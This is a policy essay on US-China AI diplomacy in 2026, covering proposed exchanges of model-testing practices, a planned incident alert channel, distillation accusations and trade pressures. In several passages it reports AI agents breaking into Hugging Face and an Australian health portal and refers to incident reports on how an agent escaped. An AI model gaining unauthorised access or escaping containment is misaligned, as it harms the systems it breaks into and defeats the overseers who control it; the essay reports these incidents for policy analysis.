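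The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the clearest account of what the two sides might exchange. In a New York speech on November 10, he said he expected them to trade "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". His plan falls between two of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues compared. Exchanging general procedures, such as when a company should test a model and who should see the results, would carry low risk and bring little gain. Exchanging the tests themselves would increase both the risk and the gain.

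Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour during the annual summit of Pacific Rim economies. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, though the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. There is no public sign that the two sides exchanged testing practices.

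The main result Bessent reported was an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said this meant neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general remark by Xi that AI should always remain under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and told another reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*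 (2026) reports that he opposed global rules on AI at the same summit.

### What would trigger an alert?

The incident channel is the closest this diplomacy comes to an exchange of safety knowledge, but it is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

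Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA disagreed somewhat about what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

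Triolo's test would probably have required the United States to tell China that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American company, but Chan's probably would not have. The break-in at the Australian health portal might have met neither test, because it happened in a third country and nobody has reported serious harm.

Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. China's 2025 rules already require this for cybersecurity incidents. The United States has no such general rule, so it may be less able to keep its part of a bargain on incident reporting. Staffing is another gap, and he thought the channel would need technical specialists.

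Even with a working channel, governments would have little reason to make urgent warnings conditional on a return. Suppose an American AI agent were about to disable a Chinese hospital. If American officials kept quiet because China had failed to report its last incident, they would endanger patients and might lead Beijing to suspect a deliberate attack. A government can reasonably demand a return for detailed follow-up reports, but it does better to send the first warning unconditionally.

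### Distillation, secrecy and trade

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build rivals. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of it. The accusations rest mainly on records that only the American companies hold, and these companies compete with the firms they accuse. Even so, the accusations have reached the highest level of diplomacy. Asia Times (2026) listed intellectual property protection, alongside the risks of frontier AI, as a leading subject for the September summit.

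The dispute affects exchanges of model access because safety testers and distillers both send a model many questions and keep the answers. Developers could limit the number of questions, since a few thousand answers would be of little use for training a competing model. They could also return scores without the full answers, or have testers work on the developer's premises. These precautions suit tests of how a model responds, but they would exclude most research on its internal workings, which requires the weights.

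China would also have a complaint, because many Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed. American researchers can already study those Chinese models without offering anything in return. If access had to be equal, American companies would have to grant more new access than Chinese ones, unless Chinese companies stopped releasing their weights.

Secrecy makes exchange difficult for both governments. Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful incident report describes how an agent escaped, and the other side may be able to use that description to break in. Under China's draft export rules, a Chinese laboratory might also need a licence to send an American partner a frontier model's checkpoints or source code.

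Trade disputes could also disrupt safety talks. The September agreement on AI was one item in an eight-point package that included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The current trade truce runs until January 10, 2027. Either government could suspend the AI dialogue to win concessions on chips or minerals. Some people in Beijing already distrust American motives, and Asia Times describes Chinese commentators who think Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

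Events in November were somewhat reassuring. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the American chip rules of November 16, but the leaders met three days later and Beijing announced more cooperation on AI. However, that was a vague promise, which is easy to keep during a dispute. An agreement that let Chinese testers into an American laboratory would be much easier to suspend.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. He thinks any agreement is harder to reach because China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Ten days after Bessent proposed trading testing practices, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The two positions are compatible, because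 better testing in China would make its models less dangerous, but officials who feel strongly about staying ahead may share little in a trade.

### Speed, reach and durability

Open publication has spread what researchers know much faster than exchange between governments. In the two and a half years after the Geneva talks, the two governments did not publicly exchange any test results. When OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their reports on the Hugging Face break-in, a Chinese ministry's newspaper drew on them within three days. But those reports came more than a month after the event, and a working alert channel could have passed on a warning within hours, so private exchange has the advantage when the danger is immediate.

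Publication also reaches far more people, since governments share information with each other through a few officials, who may or may not pass it to DeepSeek or Anthropic. But a private exchange can include material that no responsible laboratory would publish, such as an unpatched flaw that let an agent escape or questions about making a pathogen. Conditions are most useful for that sort of material.

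A paper also remains available after its author's government changes its policy. Conditional exchange is more fragile, as the long gap after Geneva shows, and Trump has about two years left in office. But it can last when governments put it into law, as they did after the Joint Verification Experiment. The Soviet Union collapsed a year after the test treaty took effect, and Russia took over its obligations. A deal on testing AI models would probably need a similar legal basis to outlast the leaders who made it.
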